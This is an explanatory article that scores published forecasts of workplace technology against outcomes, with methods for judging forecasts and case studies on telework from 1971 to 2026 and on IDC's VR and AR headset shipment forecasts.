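# How well consultancy and futurist forecasts of workplace technology have held up

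## Who forecasts workplace technology, and how a forecast is scored

A workplace technology forecast is a published claim about how machines or software will change work, such as how many people will work from home by a certain year, how many headsets companies will buy, or how many jobs AI will replace. Companies use these forecasts to plan budgets and hiring, governments cite them in policy papers, and newspapers put them in headlines. Most forecasts give a date, and many of those dates have passed. Comparing the forecasts with events is still often difficult, because forecasters use similar numbers for quite different claims and leave out details that a reader would need to check them.

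### The forecasters

Industry analyst firms such as Gartner, IDC and Forrester sell technology research and advice to companies that buy technology, and often to those that make it. Pollock and Williams, in *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, describe a $6 billion industry of several hundred firms, with Gartner the clear leader. The firms forecast product sales year by year, and every autumn Gartner also releases a list of predictions, usually ten, about how organisations will behave. Clients pay for the full research, but the press release announcing the predictions is free and reaches far more people. According to the trade publication Tech Monitor, journalists draw on the predictions for stories and suppliers use them to justify their product strategies. Gartner attaches a notice to its research saying that it is opinion and should not be taken as fact.

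Consultancies such as McKinsey, Deloitte and Accenture charge companies for advice on strategy and reorganisation. They publish most of their reports on the future of work for free, and in them they typically estimate how much work a technology could take over. Investment banks write for investors, so their analysts tend to forecast the size of a future market or a technology's effect on profits and economic growth.

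Futurists are writers and consultants who publish long-range descriptions of the future, usually under their own names. Alvin Toffler and Ray Kurzweil are two of the best known. A forecast's horizon is the time between its publication and the date it is about. Gartner's predictions mostly have horizons of two to five years, while a futurist may describe life several decades away.

### Four claims that look alike

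A market forecast projects units, users, dollars or market shares for a stated year. In 2011, for example, IDC predicted that Microsoft's Windows Phone would overtake Apple's iOS in market share by 2016. Tech Monitor reports that Windows Phone had less than 1% of the smartphone market by the last quarter of 2016.

Other predictions concern what people or organisations will do by a date. One of a set that Gartner (2024) published in October 2024, reprinted by the trade site APMdigest, was that through 2026, 20% of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure, eliminating more than half of their middle management posts. Checking this requires asking the organisations or counting their managers, because sales figures can't show whether it happened.

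A potential estimate is a figure for what a technology could do if everyone adopted it fully, with no claim about when or whether they will. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Agents, robots, and us* gives a much-quoted estimate that existing technologies could in theory automate activities that fill about 57% of US work hours, 44% through software agents and 13% through robots. McKinsey's researchers compared the skill each task demands with what current machines can do, including machines that exist only in laboratories. They wrote that the result was not a forecast of job losses and that adoption might take decades. They pointed to cloud computing as a reason for caution. It had been widely available since the mid-2000s, but in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud.

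Some news reports changed the meaning of McKinsey's 57% figure. The headline of eWeek's *AI Could Automate Half of US Jobs* turned hours into jobs, although the article explained that the number was technical potential. The difference is large, because machines that could do 57% of the hours in every job still could not do any job completely. Lichtenberg (2025), in *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job*, distinguished hours from jobs. Robotics and Automation News (2025) kept the words "in theory" but made the estimate depend on companies redesigning their workflows. McKinsey had attached that condition to a different number, its estimate that automation could be worth $2.9 trillion a year to the US economy by 2030.

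Surveys of managers are the remaining source of confusion. The World Economic Forum, for example, regularly asks large employers how they expect technology to change their workforces. If 40% of managers expect to cut staff, the survey is accurate so long as 40% did expect to, whatever they went on to do. The 40% also does not measure how many jobs would go, since a manager who plans to cut one post counts the same as one who plans to cut a thousand.

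### What makes a forecast checkable

To check a forecast, a reader needs a date, a quantity, a population, a definition of the important terms and a source for the outcome. Together these make up the resolution criterion, the stated measurement that decides whether the forecast came true. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the *Question writing and submission guidelines* ask question writers to name a reliable source and to consider a fallback in case it stops publishing. They also recommend a test, which they name after the psychologist Philip Tetlock: a clairvoyant should be able to say definitively whether the event happened.

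Many published forecasts would fail this test. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that looked into the accuracy of old long-range forecasts, quotes one from 1980 that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000, and one from 1964 that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Anyone can check the population forecast, but the clairvoyant would have to ask what a high-IQ machine was. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000, researchers found two sources, neither with a figure for 2000, and had to rely on some guesswork.

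A forecast that gives a date and a percentage can still be hard to score if one of its words is vague. In 1996 an analyst, later at Gartner, predicted that by 2001 distance learning would be "a mainstream activity" on 80% of campuses. Pollock and Williams (2010), in *The business of expectations*, describe watching the analyst ask an audience of more than 200, about ten years later, whether this had come true. Very few people raised their hands. The analyst then asked how many had a large share of courses mixing online and classroom teaching, got a few more hands, and concluded that "part of it is coming there". Because "mainstream" was vague, the analyst could change what counted as success. The same problem can arise when people bet money on a forecast. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether a restaurant would regularly sell cultured meat for under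 $100 by the end of 2021, which needed an arbiter because the two bettors had not defined "regularly" or "restaurant".

Gibson (2026) reported Gartner's newest list of predictions in September 2026, in *These are Gartner's top strategic predictions*. Gartner (2026) expects physical AI systems, such as robots, drones and autonomous vehicles, to assist 80% of front-line workers at international companies by 2030. Readers can practise on this prediction, and here is one way to make it checkable.

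| Element | Gartner's wording | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| Date | By 2030 | On 31 December 2030 |
| Quantity | 80% | At least 80% |
| Population | Front-line workers employed by international companies | Employees who work mainly outside an office, at the companies in the 2030 Fortune Global 500 |
| Definition | Assisted by physical AI systems | Operated or worked beside a robot, drone or self-driving vehicle on at least four days in the previous month |
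| Source of the outcome | None | A named yearly survey of employees; if it has ended, the majority verdict of three named judges |

The date is also ambiguous. Gartner wrote "by the end of 2030" elsewhere in the same list, so it is unclear whether "by 2030" includes that year. The definition of "assisted" matters most, because it has more than one fair reading. The share may be very high if it includes every warehouse worker whose parcels have passed through a sorting robot, but it may be tiny if it includes only people who operate a robot themselves.

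Some predictions are hard to score even though they include a number. Gartner (2026) predicts that 30% of employees laid off because AI replaced them "will need to be rehired" by 2029. One can count the people companies rehired, but not those they needed to rehire and did not. Predictions that name a cause are also hard to score. Gartner (2018) predicted 20 million fewer US emergency department visits by 2023 "due to" AI-enhanced virtual care for the chronically ill. Once a scorer chooses a starting year, hospital statistics can show whether visits fell, but not whether virtual care was the reason. It is sensible to score the part that can be counted and leave the cause open.

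It also helps to check the text of a forecast, because copies can differ. In October 2025 Gartner (2025) predicted that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 2,000 by the end of 2026. One stored copy of Gartner's conference summary gives the same threshold, but another gives 1,000. If the final count were 1,500, the prediction would be correct only under the lower threshold.

### Verdicts and ratios

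A forecast whose date has passed is right if the event happened by that date, right but late if it happened afterwards, wrong if it has not happened, and impossible to judge if unclear wording or missing data prevents an answer. A "right but late" verdict should include the delay in years, because many predictions come true eventually, and a company that relied on one may have bought equipment ten years too early. A potential estimate receives no verdict because it includes no claim that anything will happen by a date.

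For quantities the size of the error matters more than the verdict, because hardly any point estimate is exactly right. The forecast ratio is the forecast quantity divided by the actual one:

forecast ratio = forecast ÷ actual

If a firm forecasts sales of 50 million headsets and customers buy 5 million, the ratio of forecast to actual sales is 10. If customers buy 100 million, it is 0.5. Ratios of 10 and 0.1 are equally large errors in opposite directions, so their ordinary average (5.05) is misleading. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is 1. The same overestimate implies a larger yearly error over a shorter horizon. If forecast and actual sales start from the same base, a forecaster who is ten times too high after ten years has overestimated the yearly growth factor by about 26%, compared with about 115% for one who is ten times too high after three years.

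Errors in forecasts of shares are better measured in percentage points than as ratios. A forecast of 50% is 40 points too high if the outcome is 10%. A forecast of 2% is also five times too high if the outcome is 0.4%, but the error is only 1.6 points, and few companies would have planned differently had they known the correct figure.

No single measure is enough in every case. Forrester predicted that advertising spending would go flat in 2018, but in the UK it grew 6.3% to £23.6 billion, according to Tech Monitor. Measured against the UK total, the forecast ratio is 0.94, which looks excellent, but a client who wanted to know whether the market would grow got the wrong answer. Forecasts can also be too low, as this one was. In early 2009 Gartner projected the sharpest fall in PC shipments in history, and later that year it reported the strongest growth in seven years.

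### Why a count of hits says little

*The Finley Affair* (Murphy 1996) recounts that in 1884 John Finley, a US Army sergeant, published a study of experimental tornado forecasts, more than 95% of which had been correct. A critic soon pointed out that anyone who had forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right about 98% of the time. Tornadoes are rare, so most of Finley's correct forecasts were easy ones. Finley did have some skill, but it was not visible in the raw percentage. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, puts his improvement over random chance at 36%.

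A technology forecaster can build a good record the same way, by predicting each year that spending on software will rise or that most firms will not replace their offices with the latest device. We can only tell whether the forecaster knows anything by comparing the predictions with a simple rule, such as "last year's growth will continue" or "nothing will change". Open Philanthropy found that this comparison is usually impossible for old long-range forecasts.

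A forecaster's confidence also matters. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. If two people each get half their predictions right, an overconfident forecaster who gave every prediction a 90% chance scores 0.41, while a cautious one who gave each a 50% chance scores 0.25. The lists that Gartner released in 2018, 2025 and 2026 contain no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

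Short lists of predictions also make forecasters hard to compare. At the error rates researchers usually accept, it takes roughly 180 independent predictions to tell a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time. A forecaster who publishes ten a year would need eighteen years to make that many. It would actually take longer, because predictions on the same list are seldom independent. If companies adopt AI agents more slowly than Gartner expects, for example, several of its predictions will fail together.

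### Which forecasts people remember

Nobody has scored a complete archive of what these firms, banks and writers predicted, which is the most serious limit on the evidence. Articles and talks preserve only a selection, usually chosen to make a point. Open Philanthropy noticed that writers who believe in long-range forecasting list a few prescient examples, while sceptics list a few embarrassing ones. Tech Monitor chose its examples from IDC, Gartner and Forrester because they had failed.

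Pollock and Williams note that many of the larger analyst firms make dozens of claims a day. A firm that made 24 a day over 250 working days would make 6,000 a year. If 90% turned out right, which would be an excellent record, critics would still have 600 misses a year to quote. Forrester reviews its own predictions every year, but that is no substitute for an outside count. Greg Morley, technology chief at United Living, told Tech Monitor that an independent review of what the big analyst firms got right and wrong would be worth subscribing to.

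The well-known forecasts about telework, headsets, the metaverse, chatbots and AI are therefore not a random sample. They are useful for studying how large particular errors were, in which direction they went and what the forecasters had overlooked, but not for estimating what share of all commercial forecasts come true. Even many famous failures are weak evidence that the share is low.

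## Telework forecasts, 1971 to 2026

Telework, also called telecommuting or remote work, means doing a job away from the employer's main office with the help of telephones and computers. Forecasters have been predicting when it would spread for more than fifty years, and for most of that time they greatly overestimated it. In the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic sent much of the world's office staff home to work within weeks, and forecasters then had to predict how many would continue working there.

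### What Jack Nilles proposed

People proposed telework before the word "telecommuting" existed. According to Route Fifty's *50 years of bold predictions about remote work*, Alan Kiron, a scientist at the US Patent Office, wrote in The Washington Post in 1969 about "dominetics", a life of work and communication centred on the home. *Commuters -- Stay Home!* (Young, 1971) turned the proposal into a slogan. Jack Nilles, a former NASA engineer at the University of Southern California, coined "telecommuting" and ran the first formal test in 1973 and 1974.

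Nilles's team studied an insurance company in Los Angeles with more than 2,000 employees, who each travelled an average of 34.4 kilometres a day. Hardly anyone had a computer at home, so the plan was to split the headquarters into satellite offices and let clerical workers report to the nearest one. *Commentary*, a chapter Nilles wrote about ten years later, reports that productivity rose 15% and yearly staff turnover fell from 33% to zero. Nilles added that part of such gains might come from the Hawthorne effect, in which people work harder because management is taking an interest in them. The company's president ended the programme despite these results. In *The Original Report*, Nilles blames the programme's "radical nature" and notes that the same insurer was offering telecommuting thirty years later.

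The best-known claims in the team's book, *The Telecommunications-Transportation Tradeoff* (1976), are conditional. In passages quoted in Government Executive's *The Invention of Telecommuting*, the team wrote that people with shorter commutes would have more time for their families, and that local offices could allow more part-time work. They called some of these ideas "quite speculative". They also calculated that a 1% cut in commuting could potentially save 5.36 million barrels of oil.

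Forecasts with numbers and dates came later. According to a 1981 news story reprinted in Interesting Ideas' *Work From Home*, Nilles said that up to 10 million people might be telecommuting by 1990 if trends remained favourable. A low outcome cannot strictly refute an upper limit, but readers would have taken the figure as a rough guide to the number to expect, and it was ambitious. In the *Commentary* chapter, which dates from 1983 or later, Nilles put the number of Americans telecommuting outside formal company programmes at 20,000 to 30,000, and counted little more than two dozen organisations that had ever run such a programme. To get from 30,000 to 10 million in the seven years from 1983 to 1990, the number would have had to more than double every year. Even starting from 300,000, it would have had to grow by 65% a year.

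Two other forecasts in the chapter are easier to judge. Nilles thought that at least 80% of US households could have capable computers by the turn of the century, but the Census Bureau found a computer in 51% in August 2000. He also expected that, a decade on, probably fewer than 10% of telecommuters would work at home full time and most would work there part of the week. The forecast of part-week telework looks right, since Mokhtarian (1996), in *The information highway*, estimated that Californian telecommuters worked remotely 1.2 days a week on average in 1991.

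### The electronic cottage and the AT&T forecast

In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler gave telework its most famous image, the "electronic cottage", a home equipped with computers and communications in which people would once again work where they lived. The home would become "a central unit in the society of tomorrow". Toffler wrote that if even 10 to 20% of the workforce moved home over the next 20 to 30 years, the economy, the cities and the family would change almost beyond recognition, but he did not forecast how many people would do so.

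The US census asks people how they usually get to work and records those who mostly work at home. Their share was 3.2% in 2000 and 4.5% in the mid-2010s, roughly double the 1980 share, Government Executive reports. It did not reach Toffler's 10% in the period the book named, but it passed 13% in the 2020s, and few would say that the family changed beyond recognition. Toffler also foresaw one of the obstacles, warning against underestimating the need for face-to-face contact in business.

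Writers on telework often repeat a more extreme forecast, attributed to AT&T in 1971, that all Americans would be working from home by 1990. It cannot be traced to an AT&T document, and the quotation usually comes without a title or a speaker. Taken literally, it is hard to believe, since it would cover surgeons, farm workers and AT&T's own line crews. Someone may have said that all Americans *could* have the equipment by 1990, and later writers may have dropped the qualification, but that is a guess. The forecast should not count against AT&T until somebody finds the original.

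A forecast of this kind can be repeated from one publication to the next. Mokhtarian describes how Ilan Salomon, a transport researcher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, investigated a published forecast that telecommuting might replace 12% of all trips. It cited three sources. One contained no explicit forecast of trips replaced. Another included important reservations that the 12% forecast left out, and cited three further studies, at least one of which had no number either. Salomon also could not find the origin of a brochure's claim that telecommuting raises productivity by 200%. Mokhtarian suggests that the figure was originally 20.0% and lost its decimal point.

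### Official projections of the 1990s

Congress required the US Department of Transportation to report on telecommuting, chiefly because of its possible effect on traffic and air pollution. The resulting report, *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993), estimated that about 2 million people telecommuted and that the number could reach 7.5 to 15 million within a decade. It called all such estimates highly uncertain.

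In the closest official measure of the outcome, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that about 3.4 million employees had an arrangement to be paid for work at home in May 2001. The forecast was 2.2 to 4.4 times that number. The comparison is imperfect because the Bureau's figure leaves out informal arrangements and people who worked at a shared telework centre near home, and it is from a year or two before the forecast's date.

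Few people seem to have used the telework centres. The department had thought that a shared centre would often be more practical than the home and less threatening to managers. Mokhtarian, who was directing the opening of twelve such centres in California, found that those open for more than six months were on average 17% occupied. Many centres elsewhere had closed once their subsidies ended. Nilles's original version of telework, the satellite office, therefore did worse than working at home. He had at first expected few people to want to work at home because they would miss the company of the office.

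The definition of telecommuting affects how accurate a forecast looks as much as forecasting skill does. *Beyond telecommuting* (1994) gives 7.6 million US telecommuters in early 1993, almost four times the department's figure for the same year. The department counted full-time employees who would otherwise have commuted every day. It added that perhaps 30% of the labour force did some work at home, including the self-employed and people who took papers home in the evening. By the wider count, the number of telecommuters had already reached the bottom of the department's range for 2003 before the report was printed.

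Other projections of the decade were harder to check. PlannersWeb's *Telecommuting* (1993) estimated that telecommuters might "ultimately" hold 15 to 20 million jobs, but gave no year. A 1996 RAND study, which Nilles co-wrote and JALA International's *Publications* summarises, projected 2.3 million telecommuters in Southern California by 2015, up from slightly more than 1 million in 1995. That implies modest growth of about 4% a year. The weak point is the starting figure, because nobody has counted the region's telecommuters in 2015 by the definition used for 1995.

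Most commentators of the time gave no numbers or dates. In 1993 the management writer Peter Drucker declared commuting to the office obsolete. Elon University's database of early internet predictions records George Gilder asking in 1991 why anyone would commute once every home was on a fibre network. It also includes a 1995 prediction by the writer Clifford Stoll that held up better over the next 25 years. Stoll doubted that working from home would replace offices, because isolation would weaken loyalty and a house is full of interruptions.

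| Forecast | Target year | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1971 (untraced): all Americans work from home | 1990 | 3% mostly worked at home in the 1990 census | Wrong if genuine |
| Toffler, 1980: society transformed if 10–20% of workers move home | 2000–2010 | 3.2% in 2000, about 4% in 2010 | None, because conditional |
| Nilles, 1981: up to 10 million US telecommuters | 1990 | About 2 million in 1993 on the narrow count, 7.6 million on the wide one | Ratio of about 5 or 1.3, and higher for 1990 itself |
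| Nilles, 1983 or later: most telecommuters part time | About 1995 | Average of 1.2 days a week in California, 1991 | Right |
| US Department of Transportation, 1993: 7.5–15 million | 2003 | 3.4 million paid to work at home, 2001 | Ratio of 2.2 to 4.4 |
| PlannersWeb, 1993: 15–20 million jobs | None | None | Impossible to judge |
| RAND, 1996: 2.3 million in Southern California | 2015 | No matching count | Impossible to judge |

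### Why the forecasts ran high

In *Technological change and social forecasting* (1998), Salomon concluded that forecasters had typically overestimated how many people would adopt telecommuting, for two kinds of reason. First, people wanted the forecasts to be true, because telecommuting was expected to relieve congestion without new roads or taxes, and various groups had an interest in its success. Second, forecasters paid close attention to the technology and much less to the social arrangements that determine whether anyone uses it. Salomon proposed starting instead with what alternatives a particular worker has and why that worker would choose one over another.

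The older method counted the people whose jobs mainly involved information and treated most of them as future telecommuters. A choice-based forecast narrows that number with several further questions, and leaving one out amounts to assuming that the answer is "everyone". To take invented figures, suppose that half of all workers could do their jobs remotely, half of those want to, half of those have a manager who agrees, and the remaining workers stay home one day in five. Then 50% of workers could telework, but only 2.5% of all working days would be spent at home.

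Mokhtarian cites two careful trials, in California and around Seattle, in which telecommuters travelled about 75% less on days when they worked remotely. One reviewer found this figure too extravagant to believe, having missed that it covered only telecommuters on those days. In 1991 about 6% of California's workforce telecommuted, on 24% of their working days, or 1.4% of all working days. After allowing for all other driving, Mokhtarian's team estimated that telecommuting saved half of one percent of the miles driven in the state, too little to detect on the roads.

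*Overestimation Reduction in Forecasting Telecommuting as a TDM Policy*, by Gil Tal, a transport researcher at the University of California, Davis, examines how the forecasts changed. It covers thirteen estimates, the first from 1969, of how much driving telecommuting would save in or after 2000. The 1969 estimate multiplied the number of commuting trips by an assumed share for each occupation. The top of its range was a figure labelled extreme optimism, and the bottom was half that. In 1978 a researcher named Obermann used the same shares to calculate an upper limit, and described the result as "Not so much forecast as a statement of potential". Later forecasters used the same method, often without heeding this warning.

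The estimates fell as researchers learned more. If the 1969 estimate is excluded, year of publication alone accounts for about 62% of the variation between them. Tal argues that early forecasters could quantify telework's potential but could only describe the obstacles in words, so their totals left the obstacles out. Sceptics were writing in the early 1970s, but they had no figures to counter the optimists'. Some of the later improvement was also smaller than it seemed. The Department of Transportation's 1993 forecast rested on much the same assumptions as forecasts from the 1980s, and its figure for 2000 was lower mainly because it assumed adoption would peak later.

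Tal compared the forecasts with each other rather than with outcomes, because good data on outcomes did not exist. The decline in the forecasts over time does not prove that the early ones were wrong, and Tal allows that changes in fuel costs and technology may have contributed to it. The census and labour figures supply some of the missing data, and they also suggest that the early forecasts were too high.

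### Whether managers held it back

Nilles explained the slow growth differently, telling a journalist in an article carried by Government Executive that "technology was not the limiting factor". He said changes in the culture of organisations and their management mattered far more, both in 1974 and four decades later. According to the *Commentary* chapter, managers' main fear was that staff would slack off once out of sight. Nearly all the company trials depended on one enthusiastic manager, and those that stalled did so because that manager had left.

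Evidence from people with less at stake supports this. In 1981 the sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz expected employees to champion telecommuting and conservative managers to resist it, because they could not supervise workers they could not see. FMLink's *Global survey predicts upsurge in teleworking* describes an Economist Intelligence Unit survey of 237 senior executives. The biggest obstacle they reported was difficulty in monitoring remote workers' output, cited by 56%, yet they expected telework to rise by 26 percentage points. In 2013 the technology company Yahoo discouraged its staff from working at home, although it had the tools it needed.

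The explanation also suits Nilles, who made a living advising companies on telework, because if managers are to blame, the potential was always there and the forecasts were merely early. Workers had their own reasons to stay in the office. When Continental Bank in Chicago sent two typists home with computers in 1978, one was content, but the other grew lonely and was pleased to come back. Route Fifty treats the wish for company as the more persistent of the two barriers. Technology also limited telework for some of the period, since a clerk in 1985 could not have joined a video meeting or opened the firm's files from home. Those limits had gone by about 2010, yet a 2014 IBM survey of English-speaking countries found that only 9% of employees teleworked even some of the time.

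### The jump of 2020

The pandemic was close to an experiment on this question. Office workers had largely the same laptops, broadband and software in April 2020 as in February, and Skype had been available since 2003 and Zoom since 2013. But managers could no longer refuse telework, and working at home no longer meant being away from colleagues who were in the office. At the peak in spring 2020, Americans did around 60% of their paid working days at home, according to the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. In census figures, the share of workers who mostly work at home rose from 5.7% in 2019 to 17.9% in 2021, then fell to about 13% by 2024, still more than twice the level before the pandemic.

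No reasonable trend line would have predicted this. The census share grew by about 3% a year between 2000 and 2019. Extending that trend would have given a forecast of 6.1% for 2021, a third of the actual share, and would not have reached the 2024 level until about 2047. This simple method had been more accurate than all the forecasts of earlier decades, which were too high, but this time its forecast would have been too low.

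The best evidence for Nilles's view is that the share stayed high after offices reopened. If people had worked in offices before 2020 because the work was better done there, most of them should have gone back when they could. Barrero, Bloom and Davis found that working from home had gone better than people expected, that workers and employers had spent time and money equipping themselves for it, and that the stigma attached to it had faded. A company that allowed telework in 2015 had to work out the difficulties alone and risked looking unserious to its clients, whereas in 2020 the clients were at home too. But the pandemic changed more than norms, because it also forced people to buy equipment and learn to use it.

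### Forecasts made during and after the pandemic

Forecasters and journalists often confuse three common measures of telework: the share of people who work only from home, the share who work from home on at least some days, and the share of all paid days that people work at home. For example, an office might have ten full-time employees, of whom one always works at home, three work at home two days a week and six never do. Then 10% of employees are fully remote, 40% work at home on at least some days, and 22% of paid days (11 out of 50 each week) are worked at home.

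In November 2020 the McKinsey Global Institute published *What's next for remote work*, an analysis of 2,000 tasks and 800 jobs in nine countries. The institute concluded that more than 20% of the workforce could work remotely three to five days a week as effectively as in an office, and that more than half had little or no opportunity to work remotely. In 2024, roughly 13% of US workers mostly worked at home. If McKinsey's estimate holds for the United States, about three-fifths of the Americans who could work remotely that often were doing so within four years, a quick uptake compared with that of cloud computing.

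In December 2020, after surveying hiring managers about their plans, Upwork forecast that 36.2 million Americans would be working remotely by 2025. Upwork runs an online marketplace for freelance work, so it gains when firms hire remotely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 35.5 million people who teleworked or worked at home for pay in the first quarter of 2024, 22.9% of those at work, and its monthly figures for 2025 were similar. The forecast was close to this total, but only about half of these people worked at home for all their hours. Upwork's survey had asked about fully remote workers, and by that measure the forecast was about double the actual number.

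*Why Working from Home Will Stick* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021) forecast that Americans would work 20% of full paid days at home after the pandemic, compared with 5% before it. Its survey of some 30,000 people asked, among other things, how many days a week their employers planned to let them work at home. The continuing survey put the share at between 25 and 28% in 2024 and 2025, so by that measure the forecast was somewhat too low, at 0.7 to 0.8 times the actual share. The government figures suggest a lower share. If half of the 22.9% who teleworked did so all the time and the other half did so two days in five, the share of working time would be about 16%, and the forecast would be too high by a quarter. The true share is probably between the two surveys' estimates, a range that includes the forecast of 20%.

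The accounting and consulting firm KPMG surveys chief executives every year. In 2023, 64% of them expected a full return to the office within three years for jobs traditionally done there. In 2024, 83% expected one within three years. Some large employers did order a full return. Amazon required five days a week in the office from January 2025, and the US government called its staff back the same month. For the majority in 2023 to be right, the national share of days worked at home would have to collapse by 2026. It barely changed between 2023 and 2025, and the census figure for 2026 is not due until 2027.

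| Forecast | What it measured | Outcome in the US | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey Global Institute, 2020: over 20% could work remotely 3–5 days a week | Potential | About 13% mostly at home, 2024 | None |
| Upwork, 2020: 36.2 million remote workers by 2025 | Fully remote workers | About 35 million on any days, about half of them fully remote | Ratio of about 1 if hybrid workers count, about 2 if not |
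| Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2021: 20% of paid days | Days at home | 25–28% in their survey, about 16% implied by official data | Ratio of 0.7 to 1.25 |
| KPMG, 2023: 64% of chief executives expect a full return by 2026 | Executives' expectations | Little change up to 2025 | Majority view very probably wrong |
| KPMG, 2024: 83% expect it by 2027 | Executives' expectations | Date not reached | Open |

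Barrero, Bloom and Davis came closest. Their forecast and that of KPMG's chief executives both rested on what employers intended, but the economists asked employees about a specific number of days in their own jobs, when employers already had a year's experience of telework. KPMG asked chief executives of large companies to choose between broad descriptions of the future, and many had an interest in the answer. In the 2023 survey, 87% said they were likely to give better assignments, raises or promotions to staff who came into the office. Chief executives had also changed their minds quickly before. The share who told KPMG they planned to reduce their office space fell from 69% in August 2020 to 17% by early 2021.

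## Virtual reality headsets at work

A virtual reality (VR) headset covers the eyes with screens and replaces the wearer's surroundings with a computer-generated scene. An augmented reality (AR) headset leaves the surroundings visible and adds text or images to them, and a mixed reality headset can switch between the two. Companies hoped to use them to train staff, inspect designs and guide repairs. Forecasts about headsets are easier to score than forecasts about telework because research firms count the devices. IDC, which published its first worldwide headset forecast in 2016, tracks shipments, the units that makers send to shops and customers. Shipment figures don't show whether anyone wears the headsets. IDC supplies both the forecasts and most of the shipment figures used to check them, so comparing the two cannot reveal errors in the counting.

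### Forecasts for 2020

In April 2016, IDC forecast that 110.4 million headsets would ship in 2020, 64.8 million of them VR and 45.6 million AR (IDC 2016). By early 2017 it had cut the total to 76 million, according to THE Journal's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Shipments to Double Each Year Through 2020*. In March 2020, IDC's *AR and VR Headsets Will See Shipments Decline in the Near Term* put the 2020 total at 7.1 million.

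About 5.8 million AR and VR headsets shipped in 2020, based on IDC's *AR/VR Headset Shipments Grew Dramatically in 2021*, which gives 11.2 million for 2021, an increase of 92.1%. The three forecasts were therefore 19, 13 and 1.2 times the actual figure. Counterpoint Research's *Oculus Captures Half of XR Headset Market in 2020* (2021) also shows no surge in 2020, reporting that shipments fell 9%.

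The forecast of 76 million headsets in 2020 implied growth of 108.3% a year from 2015, when makers must have shipped about 1.9 million. Actual shipments grew by 25% a year, to 5.8 million. Starting from 2015 makes growth look stronger, because the first big VR launches raised shipments to 10.1 million in 2016. Shipments then fell by about 13% a year until 2020, while meeting the forecast would have required growth of about 65% a year.

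IDC's forecast was much further off for AR, the kind of headset it mainly associated with work, than for VR. In 2016 it forecast 45.6 million AR headsets for 2020, about 66 times the roughly 0.7 million it expected in March of that year. Its VR forecast was about 10 times the later figure.

### Whether phone viewers explain the miss

The most common early VR device was a phone viewer, such as Samsung's Gear VR, which held the user's smartphone behind lenses. IDC counted phone viewers in its 2016 forecast but excluded those without electronics, such as Google Cardboard. According to IDC's *Demand for augmented reality/virtual reality headsets expected to rebound in 2018* (2018), phone makers had often bundled viewers with their handsets, and when they stopped in 2017, few people bought one separately. In March 2020, IDC expected phone viewers to make up only 0.4 million of 7.1 million headsets.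 In September 2023, IDC (2023) left them out because so few remained.

The disappearance of phone viewers explains little of the error. IDC did not say in its 2016 release how many phone viewers it expected in 2020. But even if all 64.8 million VR units in the forecast were phone viewers, the other 45.6 million units, all AR, would still be almost eight times the number of headsets of every kind that makers shipped that year.

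Later IDC releases allow a more exact check because they separate phone viewers from other headsets. *Virtual Reality Moves from the Pocket to the PC and Console* (December 2017) forecast 59.2 million headsets for 2021, about 15.5% of them phone viewers. Excluding those lowers the forecast to 50 million and the ratio of forecast to actual headsets from 5.3 to 4.5. *AR Headset Prevalence is Still a Few Years Out* (September 2018) excluded phone viewers and forecast 53.1 million headsets for 2022, six times the actual number.

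Without phone viewers, however, the market grew. In its September 2018 release, IDC expected shipments of headsets with their own screens to rise 31% that year to 4.2 million, which implies 3.2 million in 2017. By 2020 the number was between 5.4 and 5.8 million, so shipments of these headsets grew by around 20% a year while IDC's total was shrinking. IDC was right that buyers would move to better devices, but it greatly overestimated how many would.

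### A surge that kept moving

IDC kept forecasting annual totals of 50 million headsets or more, four or five years ahead. It forecast 99.4 million for 2021 in *Worldwide Augmented and Virtual Reality Headset Market to Hit 99.4 Million Units* (2017) and 68.6 million for 2023 in *Augmented Reality and Virtual Reality Headsets Poised for Significant Growth* (2019). It did not cut its long-range forecast to 35.1 million, for 2026, until December 2022 (IDC, 2022).

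The last of these dates has almost arrived. In June 2026, IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026) forecast 3.2 million mixed reality headsets and 3 million glasses with displays for the year, or about 6.2 million in total. Omdia, another research firm, expects the same total, according to Cyprus Mail (2026).

| Forecast published | Target year | Forecast (millions) | Actual (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
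| April 2016 | 2020 | 110.4 | 5.8 | 19 |
| Turn of 2017 | 2020 | 76 | 5.8 | 13 |
| March 2017 | 2021 | 99.4 | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| December 2017 | 2021 | 59.2 | 11.2 | 5.3 |
| March 2018 | 2022 | 68.9 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| March 2019 | 2023 | 68.6 | 6.7 | 10 |
| March 2020 | 2024 | 76.7 | 7.4 | 10 |
| March 2022 | 2026 | Over 50 | About 6.2 expected | About 8 |
| December 2022 | 2026 | 35.1 | About 6.2 expected | 5.7 |

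One forecast from these years was much too low. In June 2021 IDC expected VR shipments to grow 28.9% that year, to about 6.5 million. Actual shipments were close to 11 million because consumers stuck at home bought so many of Meta's cheap Quest 2 headsets. The ratio of forecast to actual shipments was 0.6.

IDC then forecast growth of 46.9% for 2022, but *Global Shipments of AR/VR Headsets Decline Sharply in 2022* (IDC, 2023) reports that shipments fell 20.9% to 8.8 million. For 2023, IDC first forecast a rebound of 31.5%. In March of that year, *Slower Growth for AR/VR Headset Shipments in 2023 but Strong Growth Forecast* (IDC, 2023) cut this to 14%, or 10.1 million headsets, and on 20 December *AR/VR Headset Market Forecast to Decline 8.3% in 2023* (IDC, 2023) cut it to 8.1 million. Three months later, IDC (2024) reported a fall of 23.5%, which implies shipments of about 6.7 million. The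 March forecast was 1.5 times that figure, and the December forecast, made with eleven days of the year left, was 1.2 times. Such a late forecast can miss by this much because Christmas sales matter a great deal, and makers shipped almost half of 2021's headsets in the last quarter.

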